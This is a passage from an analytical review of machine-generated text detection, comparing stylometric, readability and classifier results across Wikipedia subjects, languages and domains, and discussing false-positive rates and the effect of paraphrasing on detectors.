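ChatGPT's sentences are shorter on average in all ten subjects. If there were no real difference, all ten gaps would be in the same direction only about once in 500 tries. But the gap averages 2.5 words, while Wikipedia's own averages differ by up to 5.1 words between subjects. ChatGPT's history articles have longer sentences than Wikipedia's biology articles, so one threshold on sentence length can't work for all subjects. The best threshold for these twenty averages is about 20.5 words, and it still misclassifies Wikipedia's averages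 for biology and geography and ChatGPT's average for politics. Lowering it enough to classify Wikipedia's biology average correctly would misclassify ChatGPT's averages for history, IT, politics and sports.

Paragraph length works much better. Any threshold between 53 and 73 words separates all twenty averages, because ChatGPT's paragraphs were about equally long in every subject. Wikipedia's varied much more, from an average of 73 words in IT to 107 in music.

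These are averages over ten texts each, so they give little indication of how many individual articles a threshold would misclassify. The gaps in sentence length also change with the prompt. With the human-style prompt, the gap falls from 4.3 words to 2.9 in music and rises from 2.7 to 4.2 in sports, although the human excerpts are the same. The gap in IT is under one word with both prompts, so IT is the subject most likely to be hard to classify, but ten excerpts are too few to be confident.

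Total word counts also depend on the subject. Human sports excerpts average 469 words and ChatGPT's sports articles 290, while in IT the averages are 292 and 262. ChatGPT's history articles average 302 words, which is longer than the human IT excerpts. Total word count would therefore help a classifier more in sports than in IT.

Rephrasing does not consistently raise or lower either measure. The rephrased paragraphs average between 78 and 123 words, depending on the subject, a range that overlaps almost completely with the human one. Rephrasing shortened the average sentence by 2.5 words in politics but lengthened it by 2.3 in visual arts. In biology, IT, religion and sports, the change was 0.2 words or less. If individual texts follow these averages, a classifier trained on politics to treat shorter sentences as a sign of rephrasing would do worse than chance on visual arts.

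### Why subjects differ before a chatbot is involved

Wikipedia's subjects already differed in readability long before ChatGPT. Yasseri, Kornai and Kertész (2012), in *A practical approach to language complexity*, computed the Gunning fog index for about 50 articles in each of ten categories, using Wikipedia's text from the end of 2010. Five of the categories cover topics and five cover the people associated with them:

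| Topic | Fog, articles on the topic | Fog, biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy / philosophers | 17.2 | 15.9 |
| Physics / physicists | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| Politics / politicians | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Songs / singers | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| Sport clubs / athletes | 12.2 | 13.1 |

The margins of error are between 0.3 and 0.7, so the 5.0-point difference between philosophy and sport clubs is not due to chance. Fog is 0.4 times the sum of the average sentence length and the percentage of long words, so 5.0 points correspond to 12.5 in that sum. Philosophy articles could have sentences that are 12.5 words longer, 12.5 more long words in every hundred, or some mixture of the two. The average gap of 2.5 words per sentence between Wikipedia and ChatGPT changes the fog index by only 1.0. ChatGPT may also use more or fewer long words than Wikipedia, so the full difference in fog could be larger or smaller,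 but a detector that relies on fog has to find a fairly small difference among much larger differences between subjects.

Technical vocabulary is the most obvious cause. Any writer would find it hard to write about philosophy without words like "epistemology" and "metaphysical". Proper names also contribute. Yasseri and colleagues report that encyclopedias use about three times as many of them as ordinary English, and their fog formula does not exclude them, so each mention of "Barcelona" raises the score of an article on a football club.

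Dates and results affect the counts in other ways. Flesch's rule for figures makes a history article full of years look easier. A list of match results may have no full stops, so a program can count it as one very long sentence or, if it splits the text at line breaks, as dozens of very short ones. Yasseri and colleagues don't separate these effects, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

Yasseri and Kertész (2012) write in *Value production in a collaborative environment* that science and philosophy articles are less readable than, for example, biographies. This is true overall, but the readability of biographies also varies with their subject. Biographies of philosophers are harder to read than articles on politics, and biographies of athletes are slightly harder than articles on sport clubs. The five topics rank in the same order in the Simple English Wikipedia, a separate edition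 whose editors try to use easy language. Scores there range from 12.7 for philosophy to 10.1 for sport clubs, so trying to write simply reduces the differences between subjects but doesn't remove them.

Readability also varies with the choice of articles within a subject. Sport clubs have the lowest fog index in the table, 12.2, but the sports excerpts that Mindner and colleagues used average 23 words per sentence, the third-longest of their ten subjects. A fog index of 12.2 means that the average sentence length and the percentage of long words add up to 30.5. If sentences about clubs also averaged 23 words, only 7.5 percent of the words could be long. That is possible, but the two samples more likely contain different kinds of article. Yasseri and colleagues compared 20 heavily disputed articles, such as those on anarchism and Jesus, with 20 quiet ones, such as those on deer and York. The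 disputed articles had an average fog index of 16.5 and the quiet ones 11.6, a gap about as large as the one between philosophy and sport clubs. A detector therefore can't infer much about an article's sentences from a subject label such as biology.

One way around the problem is to compare each subject with its own past. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, did this for eight categories of Wikipedia articles, including art, biology, chemistry and sports, with between 31,000 and 55,000 articles in each. They used words instead of sentence lengths, and counted only the 10,000 most common words in Google's collection of digitized books, to limit the influence of technical terms. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, revise some of Wikipedia's best articles, and measured how much more or less often each word appeared afterwards. If a share η of a category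 has gone through such a model, the frequency of each word should change by

change = η × f × r

where f is the word's frequency in that category from 2018 to 2020 and r is its relative change under revision. Suppose "crucial" appeared 100 times per million words in chemistry articles, and revision makes it 50 percent more common. If it now appears 100.5 times, η is 1 percent. The real estimate combines many words and subtracts the trend from before ChatGPT.

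Huang and colleagues estimate an effect of about 1 percent in certain categories, and acknowledge that the estimate varies with the words and texts they choose. The estimate also assumes that editors use models much as the simulation did. The method can estimate how much of a category has changed, but it can't identify which articles changed, because a single article contains too few of these words. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade of real Wikipedia pages fell after 2020 and then rose, so a readability threshold for chemistry or sports would need updating even if it had once been right.

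### Detection results by field

No later study appears to report detection accuracy for encyclopedia articles by school subject. The closest results, in *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), are for the sciences, the humanities and the social sciences. The study collected human text from Wikipedia, research papers and old books and had five models polish it, so its machine text is closer to Mindner's rephrased texts than to the generated ones.

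Binoculars is a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models. On text that GPT-3.5 had polished, its F1 was 0.68 in the sciences, 0.80 in the humanities and 0.79 in the social sciences. Flagging every text would give 0.67, so Binoculars was close to useless in the sciences. RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers trained separately on each field, scored between 0.98 and 0.99 in all three. The field made a large difference to Binoculars, which applies a threshold to one measurement, but almost none to RoBERTa, which had plenty of training text from each field. Liu and colleagues also found that the best thresholds varied a lot between fields, which fits the problem with sentence length in Mindner's corpus.

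These results don't isolate the effect of subject, because the fields also differ in type of text and in length. The science texts include excerpts from research papers, and the humanities texts include excerpts from books. In history, the human samples average about 1,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and GPT-3.5's versions about 240. In chemistry, where all the human text came from Wikipedia, the human samples average 173 tokens and GPT-3.5's versions 192. A classifier that used length would do much better on history than on chemistry for reasons unrelated to how historians or chemists write.

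Student essays offer finer categories but very small samples. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (Gehring and Paaßen, 2025) tests detectors on a collection that includes 439 university essays from 35 disciplines. This is about a dozen essays per discipline, only slightly more than the ten texts per subject in Mindner's corpus. Understanding the differences between, say, history and archaeology would take many times as many essays.

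### French, German and Spanish

In December 2023, Schaaff and colleagues extended Mindner's experiment to three more languages. For each language they used 100 human texts, 100 generated ones and 100 rephrased ones on the same ten subjects, with the plain prompts written in that language. They again reported accuracy for all subjects combined. The table shows the best accuracy of their three classifiers, in percent. All rows except the last are for generated text.

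| Feature group | English | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 92 | 94 | 90 | 98 |
| Text vector | 95 | 94 | 94 | 91 |
| Perplexity | 87 | 69 | 81 | 83 |
| List lookup | 79 | 76 | 79 | 82 |
| Semantic | 75 | 67 | 64 | 76 |
| Readability | 63 | 65 | 57 | 74 |
| Error-based | 56 | 63 | 67 | 71 |
| AI feedback | 62 | 52 | 50 | 52 |
| All features | 98 | 95 | 97 | 99 |
| Best result on rephrased text | 79 | 89 | 72 | 86 |

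With all features, accuracy on generated text was between 95 and 99 percent. Each language had 100 decisions, so the range is only from one mistake to five, and the order of the four languages means little. The document features alone reached at least 90 percent in every language, probably for much the same reason as in English. ChatGPT's paragraphs averaged 51 words in French, 52 in Spanish and 43 in German, compared with 75, 84 and 61 in the human texts. The gap is smallest in German, where the document features also scored lowest.

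The English row for document features should be read with some caution. The best score was 97 percent in the first study and is 92 percent here, although both studies used the same number of texts. Between the studies, Schaaff and colleagues moved the two counts of personal pronouns out of the group and the count of special characters into it. The score of the multilayer perceptron (the simple neural network) fell from 97 to 87 percent. If such a small change in the features can lower a score by ten points, differences of a few points between languages are not worth explaining.

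Larger differences may come from the tools. Schaaff and colleagues computed perplexity with a separate version of GPT-2 for each language, so the 69 percent in French may reflect the French version more than French prose. For sentiment and subjectivity, they used separate French and German packages but first used Google to translate the Spanish texts into English. The translated Spanish texts still gave 76 percent, about the same as the English ones.

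The readability group ranged from 57 percent in German to 74 percent in Spanish. Schaaff and colleagues warn that the Flesch formulas were made for English words, sentences and syllables, and may represent other languages less well. For example, "human rights violation" is three words with seven syllables, while the German "Menschenrechtsverletzung" is one word with six. If an English sentence containing the phrase has 20 words and 32 syllables, its Reading Ease is 51.2. Replacing the phrase with a single six-syllable word leaves 18 words and 31 syllables, which lowers the score to 42.9, even though the meaning is the same and a German reader would not find the compound especially hard.

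Many everyday Spanish words have more syllables than their English equivalents, such as "ventana" for "window", so the English formula makes ordinary Spanish look difficult. In French, a program needs a rule for whether the mostly silent final "e" in a word like "ville" counts as a syllable. Kincaid and colleagues fitted the grade-level formula to the scores of US Navy personnel reading English, so an American school grade for a German article has no clear meaning.

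These problems don't necessarily make a detector less accurate. If every German text scores 30 points too low, the classifier learns a lower threshold. Weighting sentence length and word length wrongly may not matter much either, because a classifier that has both Flesch scores can in principle recover the average sentence length and average word length. Errors in counting syllables would do more harm, because they add noise that no threshold can remove.

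The low German score probably has a simpler cause, which is that the human and generated sentences are about the same length. The published totals work out to about 17 words per sentence for the human texts and 16 for the generated ones, and since the sentence totals are rounded to the nearest hundred, the true gap could be zero. In Spanish the averages are about 27 and 22, which gives a readability formula a much larger difference to measure. The French gap is similar, at about 26 and 20, but the readability group reached only 65 percent. Perhaps the French sentence lengths vary more from text to text, or differences in word length partly cancel the effect. Schaaff and colleagues don't publish the figures needed to test either explanation.

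Error counts did worst in English, at 56 percent, and best in Spanish, at 71. Length doesn't explain this difference well, because the human texts are about 40 percent longer than the generated ones in both languages. In German, the human texts are shorter than ChatGPT's, at 205 words against 229, and error counts still reached 67 percent. But LanguageTool has different rules for each language and may flag foreign names more often in one than in another. Without a list of the flagged words, the Spanish result isn't evidence that Spanish-speaking editors make more mistakes.

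Asking ChatGPT whether it had written a text was useless outside English. In Spanish, the F1 was 7.3 percent with two of the three classifiers on generated text, and zero with one of them on rephrased text. Schaaff and colleagues say the feature led the classifiers to label almost every text as AI-generated, but this seems backwards, because an F1 near zero means that the classifier identified almost none of the machine texts and labeled nearly everything human.

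### Rephrased text and false alarms across languages

On rephrased text, the best accuracy ranged from 72 percent in German to 89 in French. This is too large a difference to be chance, and it follows the number of paragraphs quite closely:

| | French | Spanish | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs, human texts | 415 | 450 | 415 | 335 |
| Paragraphs, rephrased texts | 157 | 190 | 255 | 256 |
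| Reduction | 62% | 58% | 39% | 24% |
| Best accuracy | 89% | 86% | 79% | 72% |

The rephrased texts were easier to detect in languages where ChatGPT merged or dropped more paragraphs. With only four languages, this order could arise by chance about once in 24 tries, but the document features support the same explanation. They scored 86 percent in French and Spanish, 78 in English and 72 in German, while the text vectors, which depend on wording, varied much less, from 72 to 79 percent. The French texts were therefore probably easier to detect because ChatGPT condensed them more, not because its French wording is unusually easy to recognize. A prompt that told ChatGPT to keep every paragraph might remove most of this difference.

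The human texts may also differ in type between languages. The paper's ethics statement describes the corpus as based on Wikipedia and news texts, without specifying which languages include news. If one language has more news than another, part of any difference between them could come from the type of text.

For comparison, Schaaff and colleagues ran ZeroGPT, a commercial detector that accepts all four languages. Its accuracy on generated text was 78 percent in English, 65 in German, 62 in French and 60 in Spanish. If there were equal numbers of human and machine texts, its accuracy and F1 scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 43 percent of the human texts in English, 55 percent in German, 76 percent in French and 80 percent in Spanish. It caught nearly all the machine texts in English, French and Spanish, but mostly because it flagged so many texts overall.

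## Ten-sentence Wikipedia summaries against six language models

In the 2023 experiments, the human excerpts and ChatGPT's articles differed in length and layout, so a classifier could do well without relying much on style. Przystalski and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, reduced this problem by making every text ten sentences long. They took the first ten sentences of Wikipedia's articles on about 2,400 terms and had six language models describe the same terms. The six were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, LLaMa 2 and LLaMa 3 from Meta, Orca from Microsoft, and Falcon from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. All but the OpenAI models were versions small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

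In separate prompts, the researchers asked each model for two ten-sentence descriptions of the term, one "as plain text" and one in the style of a Wikipedia page. They thought the plain description might be easier to tell from Wikipedia than the imitation.

The human texts for 1,500 terms came from a ready-made copy of the Simple English Wikipedia dated March 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The texts for another 1,048 terms came from a program that downloads articles directly, presumably from the main English edition. The researchers then dropped every term whose article had fewer than ten sentences or 1,100 characters, or had references among its first ten sentences. Depending on which terms they dropped, between 57 and 62 percent of the remaining human texts are in Simple English. A direct download normally returns the current version of an article, so a few of the other texts may contain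 sentences that an editor wrote with a chatbot.

### Equal length and grouped titles

Every text has ten sentences, so the number of sentences can't help tell them apart, and raw totals of commas or stop words are much less useful. The texts can still differ in length because some have longer sentences, but Przystalski and colleagues mainly used frequencies, which divide each count by the length of the text. A text with 6 prepositions in 120 words gets the same value as one with 12 in 240.

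The ten-sentence control is slightly imperfect because language models sometimes stop mid-sentence, leaving the text one full stop short. The researchers suspect that this is one reason the number of full stops helped their classifiers.

The random split of the 2023 corpus allowed the other shortcut, because it often put one text on a term such as Vienna in the training set and another in the test set. Przystalski and colleagues avoided this with ten rounds of grouped cross-validation. In each round, a classifier trained on 4,390 texts to tell Wikipedia from one language model, then labeled 488 texts on other terms. Memorizing the vocabulary of one term therefore neither helps nor hurts the classifier.

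The ten rounds total nearly 4,900 decisions, compared with 100 per task in 2023. At 98 percent accuracy, the 95 percent confidence interval extends less than half a percentage point in each direction, so a difference of two or three points between methods is unlikely to be due to chance.

### From one tree to 3,000 frequencies

The simplest classifier was a single decision tree that used four features: comparative adjectives such as "larger", types of function word, the type-token ratio, and fronting (starting a sentence with something other than its subject, as in "In 1975 the duo split up").

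The researchers then trained boosted trees with LightGBM, a program similar to XGBoost, on two much larger sets of features. One set came from StyloMetrix, free software that computes about 196 grammatical and lexical features, including tenses, modal verbs, pronoun types, punctuation and hurtful words.

The other set had 3,000 frequencies. A program called spaCy labels each word with its part of speech and reduces it to its dictionary form, so that "wrote" and "written" both count as "write". The frequencies cover dictionary forms and parts of speech, singly and in runs of two or three, as well as grammatically linked pairs of words, such as a verb and its object. "The duo released two albums" contains the run article-noun-verb, for instance. The counts depend on spaCy, a trained program that sometimes mislabels words.

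The table shows how accurately each method separated Wikipedia from each model, in percent.

| Model | Single tree, plain prompt | Single tree, Wikipedia-style prompt | Boosted trees, StyloMetrix | Boosted trees, frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82 | 82 | 97 | 99 |
| GPT-4 | 87 | 84 | 94 | 98 |
| LLaMa 2 | 96 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| LLaMa 3 | 83 | 80 | 95 | 99 |
| Orca | 96 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
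| Falcon | 93 | 90 | 98 | 100 |

The boosted trees had the most trouble with GPT-4, making roughly 290 mistakes with the StyloMetrix features and roughly 100 with the frequencies. The single tree did worse partly because it had only four features. The researchers also left it on the default settings, which let a tree keep splitting until it fits its training texts almost perfectly, including many chance patterns. The boosted trees had at most five end points each, which limits how much any one tree can memorize.

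Przystalski and colleagues tested the boosted trees only on texts from the plain prompt, leaving out the Wikipedia-style texts because the choice of prompt had made little difference to the single tree. The Wikipedia-style prompt did lower that tree's score by about three points on GPT-4 and on LLaMa 3, so 98 percent may be slightly too high when GPT-4 is told to imitate Wikipedia.

The researchers expect text from more capable models to be harder to tell from human writing. The boosted trees' results give some support for this, since GPT-4 and LLaMa 3 texts were the hardest for them to classify. The trend is not entirely consistent, because the single tree had more difficulty with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4. Results for a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI released in 2025, fit the trend better. Shan and colleagues got a mean accuracy of only 79 percent on its texts from a linear classifier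 with surface features, against more than 90 percent for each of the other models they tested.

Przystalski and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify which of the seven sources a text came from. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels, the classifiers scored 0.72 with StyloMetrix and 0.87 with the frequencies. Both recognized Wikipedia more reliably than any of the models. Most of the confusion was within two groups, one containing the GPT models and LLaMa 3 and the other LLaMa 2, Orca and Falcon. Orca's resemblance to LLaMa 2 is not surprising, because Microsoft built Orca on a LLaMa model.

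### Names, numbers and "notable"

The researchers used SHAP to find which features mattered. It divides a classifier's score for a text into contributions from individual features. Names and numbers, including dates, were among the most important features for distinguishing Wikipedia from GPT-4, and Wikipedia had more of both. The word counts excluded names, so the classifier couldn't use a specific name such as "Vienna" as evidence, but other features still measured how many names a text had.

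The worked example is the article on The Swarbriggs, an Irish pop duo. The Wikipedia text has far more names and dates than LLaMa 2's. The seven-way classifier labeled the Wikipedia text correctly, but it mislabeled GPT-4's text as Wikipedia's and LLaMa 2's as Orca's.

Encyclopedias use so many more proper names than ordinary English that most human writing would look rather machine-like if judged by its names and dates. A model given only a title must supply every name and year from memory, and general statements are probably an easier way to fill ten sentences. Asking for six dates and the names of the band members might therefore remove much of the difference, although the researchers didn't try it. Letting the chatbot look up facts before writing could do the same.

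GPT-4 also overused certain words, especially "significant", "notable" and "despite". Wikipedia's editors keep their own lists of words that chatbots overuse, so this part of the classifier resembles what a practiced reader does. For the GPT models, the SHAP scores were spread over many small contributions, so deleting "notable" from a GPT-4 text would change little. In contrast, a few strong features were enough to identify some of the weaker models.

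GPT-4's grammar was also more uniform. The frequencies of its grammatical patterns clustered in a narrow range, while Wikipedia's had long tails, with some articles far from the average. Przystalski and colleagues consider this expected, since many people wrote the Wikipedia texts and one model with one prompt wrote the others. The difference is weak evidence that a single person writes less uniformly than GPT-4. Testing that would require a few hundred article openings by the same editor.

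### Traces of data preparation

Some of the first results reflected how the researchers had prepared the texts. They had removed non-Latin letters, double spaces, and some brackets and semicolons from the Wikipedia articles, so a classifier could use semicolons to tell chatbot text from human text even though the difference came from the cleaning. After initial experiments, the researchers noticed that punctuation features tended to pick up such traces, and they excluded punctuation from the 3,000 frequencies.

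Whitespace caused a similar problem. LLaMa 2 sometimes put two spaces between words or one at the start of a text, which a classifier can recognize without measuring style. Depending on the software, these spaces may be lost when the text is saved, and a person who pastes the text into Wikipedia may well remove them. The researchers therefore removed 83 whitespace features from the comparisons between Wikipedia and a single model, but kept them in the seven-way classifier, where whitespace was among the ten most important features.

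StyloMetrix still counted punctuation, and full stops, commas and total punctuation were all among its ten most important features in the seven-way task. The 98 percent from the frequencies is therefore better evidence of a difference in style than the 94 percent from StyloMetrix.

A side experiment suggests that other traces remained. The researchers had four programs shorten the Wikipedia articles to about ten sentences and trained decision trees to tell the results from Wikipedia's own text. Two of the programs, Sumy and Gensim, only select whole sentences from an article. The trees still distinguished Sumy's selections from Wikipedia's text with 75 percent accuracy, and Gensim's with 96 percent. Wikipedia's editors wrote the sentences on both sides, so authorship can't explain these results. The opening of an article may differ from the sentences that a program picks from the middle,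 or the software may have introduced detectable artifacts.

In the same experiment, the tree separated Wikipedia from GPT-4 with 73 percent accuracy and from LLaMa 3 with 69 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 87 and 83 percent in the table above, which also come from decision trees and the plain prompt. Taken at face value, the lower figures mean that the tree separated two sets of human sentences more accurately than it separated human sentences from GPT-4's. So high accuracy by itself is weak evidence that a classifier has learned anything about authorship.

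### Unseen models and machine paraphrase

A detector will eventually have to classify text from a language model that didn't exist when the detector was trained. To simulate this, Przystalski and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and measured how many of its texts the classifier still detected. They also paraphrased the machine texts with two programs, DIPPER and Parrot, to test whether rewording would prevent detection. Unlike in the 2023 corpus, both the original and the reworded text came from a machine.

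The table gives the recall of the classifier with the frequency features, in percent.

| Model | Absent from training | After DIPPER | After Parrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.6 | 99.95 | 99.97 |
| GPT-4 | 88.2 | 99.95 | 98.8 |
| LLaMa 2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.99 |
| LLaMa 3 | 94.1 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Orca | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.99 |
| Falcon | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.96 |

Without GPT-4 in the training data, the classifier missed nearly 12 percent of GPT-4's texts, or almost 290. Without LLaMa 3, it missed about 6 percent of LLaMa 3's texts. Leaving out any of the other four models did not reduce detection, probably because each had a similar model among the rest. The GPT-4 test was still fairly mild, because the training data included the two models most similar to it, GPT-3.5 and LLaMa 3. A model from a new family could be harder to detect.

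Paraphrasing raised recall in almost every case. A paraphrasing program is a language model, so it may add traits of machine text instead of removing them. In earlier work, people who rated a small sample of DIPPER's output found that it preserved the content in about 70 percent of cases. Someone trying to hide a chatbot's text would probably discard the rest. The test was also easier than it looks because the classifiers were trained on unparaphrased texts that included the originals of most of the paraphrases, labeled "machine". Keeping each paraphrase on the same side of the train-test split as its original would have removed this advantage.

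All these test sets contained only machine text, so the recall figures don't measure false positives. A program that flagged every text would score 100 percent throughout the table. The training data also had five or six machine texts for every human one. Unless the researchers corrected for this imbalance, a classifier would probably label doubtful texts as machine-written, which raises both recall and the rate of false positives.

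The seven-way task includes human texts, and the classifier wrongly attributed about 1.7 percent of the human-written Wikipedia openings to a language model when it used the frequencies, and about 10 percent when it used StyloMetrix. Even the lower rate matters when machine text is rare. If 20 of 1,000 openings were machine-written, the frequency-based classifier, at the same error rates, would flag nearly all 20 but also about 17 human ones, so almost half of its flags would be wrong. The 1.7 percent may be somewhat low because this classifier could still use whitespace.

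Two commercial detectors that the researchers tested in 2025 show why it is necessary to know a detector's error rates on both human and machine texts. Each received 100 human texts and 100 plain-prompt texts from each model, and GPTZero also received 100 Wikipedia-style texts from each model. Both detectors labeled every human text correctly. GPTZero also caught between 93 and 100 percent of the machine texts, but HIX labeled almost everything human and caught at most 5 percent of them.

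GPTZero did much better here than in 2023, when Mindner and colleagues' figures imply that it wrongly flagged around 38 percent of Wikipedia excerpts. With no errors in 100 texts, its true error rate for texts like these is probably below 4 percent. The detector had two more years of development, but the human texts also differed, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

### Failure on reviews and news

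The worst result came from non-encyclopedic texts in AuTexTification, a 2023 competition in detecting machine text across domains (Sarvazyan, González and colleagues, *Overview of AuTexTification at IberLEF 2023*, 2023). Entrants trained their classifiers on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, and the organizers tested them on product reviews and news. The organizers cut human texts in two, had a language model continue the first part, and trimmed the human and machine continuations to about the same length. Topic and length were therefore of little use in telling the two apart.

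The competition used macro-F1, which averages the F1 for machine texts and the F1 for human texts. Random guessing scores 0.50. Labeling every text in a balanced sample as machine-written scores 0.33, because the F1 for human texts is zero.

| Method | Macro-F1, English |
|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression on words and character sequences | 0.66 |
| Boosted trees, frequencies | 0.54 |
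| Random guessing | 0.50 |
| Boosted trees, StyloMetrix | 0.48 |

The approach that separated Wikipedia from GPT-4 with 94 to 98 percent accuracy performed at about chance level here. The organizers' baseline, a plain logistic regression, did clearly better.

Przystalski and colleagues followed the competition's rules and retrained their classifiers on its tweets, how-to articles and legal documents. The low scores indicate that rules about grammar and vocabulary that these trees learn in three domains can fail in two others. A rule based on how many names a text contains would be likely to fail, since legal documents and hotel reviews differ greatly in that respect whoever wrote them. Because the retraining didn't use the Wikipedia texts, the scores don't measure how well a detector trained on Wikipedia would do on a news report. It could do even worse.

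Text length and the models changed along with the domain. The organizers limited the machine texts to about 70 tokens for reviews and 100 for news, which is much shorter than ten sentences. A grammatical pattern that makes up 1 percent of a text occurs about once in 100 words, so its measured frequency in such short texts is mostly noise. The machine texts came from older BLOOM and GPT-3 models, which continued a human text. Most of these models didn't write in the style of a chat assistant, so a classifier would be unlikely to find GPT-4's frequent use of "notable" in their texts.

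Other methods also did poorly. A neural language model that the organizers trained for the task scored only 0.57. Five people read 40 of the texts, and most of them did about as well as chance. The competing systems tended to flag too many texts, and their average score on news was below that of random guessing.

Hand-picked grammatical features can still work. In the Spanish half of the competition, a team of linguists chose features of word form, vocabulary and discourse, and scored 0.706, almost the same as the winner's 0.708. The winner of the English half combined word frequencies and grammar errors with how predictable each word was to GPT-2. It was also the only team that split its own validation data by topic, a stricter version of grouping texts by title. Choosing features carefully and testing realistically during development may therefore matter more than whether the features are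 grammatical.

Przystalski and colleagues consider language models easy to distinguish from people "in a well-defined text generation task" but call robustness across domains debatable. They also limit their findings about particular features to the openings of Wikipedia articles, which are plain, factual and partly formulaic. These limits seem right, and they make the paper's title broader than its evidence.

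One of them then tried to improve on this with more varied training data. In *StylOch at PAN*, Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) describe the score of 0.54 as "unremarkable" and train larger boosted trees on about 564,000 texts from existing collections. They entered the classifier in a competition on essays, fiction and news, where some texts came from unfamiliar models or had been altered to avoid detection. It reached an F1 of 0.89, wrongly flagged 12.4 percent of the human texts and missed 15 percent of the machine texts. The organizers' baseline, which used word weights, had lower error rates of 10.6 and 9.3 percent respectively, and the winner's were 0.6 and 1.8 percent.

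The training data already included essays, fiction and news, so the F1 of 0.89 was measured on familiar domains and doesn't show progress over the earlier 0.54, which came from unfamiliar ones. Transfer experiments from 2026 test performance on unfamiliar domains more directly. Even in familiar domains, the false-positive rate of 12.4 percent is too high for checking an encyclopedia.

### Simple English in the human class

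More than half of the human texts in the Wikipedia corpus come from Simple English Wikipedia, whose editors try to write for children and learners. Yasseri and colleagues found that its sentences averaged 17.0 words, against 25.2 in the main edition, and that its fog index was 10.8, against 15.8. A mix of three Simple English texts to every two from the main edition would average about 20 words per sentence, which is closer than either edition alone to the 19 that ChatGPT averaged in Mindner and colleagues' corpus. The average sentence length of the combined human texts is therefore a poor guide to what a detector would find in either edition.

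Mixing ordinary and Simple English in the human text also complicates the findings about GPT-4's style. Simple English editors are supposed to prefer common words, which gives them a reason to avoid "significant" and "notable". Part of GPT-4's apparent overuse of these words may therefore only reflect the difference between ordinary and simplified English. The mixture also spreads out the human frequencies, which makes GPT-4 look more uniform by comparison.

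Some evidence suggests that the effect is modest. Yasseri and colleagues found that the two editions use parts of speech in similar proportions, much closer to each other than either is to newspaper text, and that vocabulary richness in samples of equal size differs by less than 1 percent. The mixture should therefore affect features based on parts of speech less than those based on sentence length. An estimated 12 percent of Simple English articles followed templates, such as two-sentence entries on French communes. These would be very easy to recognize, but the ten-sentence requirement must have excluded most of them.

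Przystalski and colleagues report one accuracy for both editions together, so the accuracy on ordinary Wikipedia articles is unknown, but the error counts limit how low it could be. With the frequencies, the seven-way classifier attributed about 42 human texts to a model. If all of them were among the roughly 1,000 texts from the main edition, the false-positive rate there would be a little over 4 percent instead of the combined 1.7 percent. With StyloMetrix, the same calculation gives about 25 percent instead of 10. These are worst cases, and the main edition's rates could be lower than the combined ones if Simple English caused most of the errors. Counting the errors separately for each edition would give the actual rates without a new experiment.

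## Detectors and easy-to-read text

Because the ten-sentence corpus included so much Simple English, its classifiers trained on plenty of plain prose labeled "human". A detector trained on research abstracts gets almost no such examples, so it may learn to treat plain writing as a sign of a machine and then flag people who write plainly.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2024) looked for such weaknesses by grouping test texts by style and reading difficulty and comparing a detector's results across groups. The texts came from three collections. M4 supplied abstracts of research papers, some written by people and some by language models. OutFox pairs student essays with machine-written essays on the same assignments. The researchers also took abstracts from IDMGSP, which contains 4,000 scientific papers by people and 4,000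 by machines.

Two of the detectors are versions of the language model RoBERTa. OpenAI trained one on GPT-2's output, and Doughman and colleagues trained the other on M4. The third detector, LR-GLTR, is a logistic regression on fourteen numbers from a language model's predictions. At each point in a text, the model ranks every word that could come next. Four of the numbers count how many of the text's actual words ranked in the top 10, top 100 or top 1,000, or lower. The other ten describe how probable each actual word was relative to the word the model ranked first. Like perplexity, all fourteen measure how predictable a text is, so they are not surface features.

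| Detector | Training texts | Test texts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR-GLTR | M4 abstracts | M4 abstracts, ChatGPT | 0.95 |
| LR-GLTR | M4 abstracts | M4 abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 0.79 |
| LR-GLTR | M4 abstracts | OutFox essays | 0.60 |
| LR-GLTR | M4 abstracts | IDMGSP abstracts | 0.53 |
| LR-GLTR | OutFox essays | OutFox essays | 0.91 |
| LR-GLTR | OutFox essays | IDMGSP abstracts | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa | M4 abstracts | M4 abstracts, ChatGPT | 0.99 |
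| RoBERTa | M4 abstracts | IDMGSP abstracts | 0.33 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | GPT-2 texts | GPT-2 texts | 0.95 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | GPT-2 texts | IDMGSP abstracts | 0.80 |

On IDMGSP, LR-GLTR did about as well as random guessing, and the RoBERTa model trained on M4 scored the same as a program that gives every text in a balanced sample the same label. Easy text can't explain these results, because IDMGSP consists of scientific abstracts, like the M4 training texts. The evidence on reading difficulty comes from the essays.

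### Results by reading difficulty

Doughman and colleagues measured difficulty with Flesch Reading Ease, which gives easier text a higher score, and plotted how well LR-GLTR, trained on abstracts, did on essays at each level. It made very few errors on the most difficult essays. As the essays got easier, it missed more of the machine-written ones and often mistook human-written ones for machine text. The researchers show this in a chart but give no table of accuracy by difficulty band.

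LR-GLTR may raise false alarms on easy essays because they contain more common words. It doesn't use a readability score, but short words tend to be common, and a language model ranks common words highly. Plain writing therefore looks predictable, and LR-GLTR scores predictable text as more likely to be machine-written. This doesn't explain why it also caught fewer of the easy machine essays, which should have been easier to catch for the same reason. On easy text, the detector seems to have been worse at telling human from machine writing, as well as flagging too much of it. Easy essays are also less like the abstracts it was trained on, so the chart can't separate the effect of reading level from the effect of text type.

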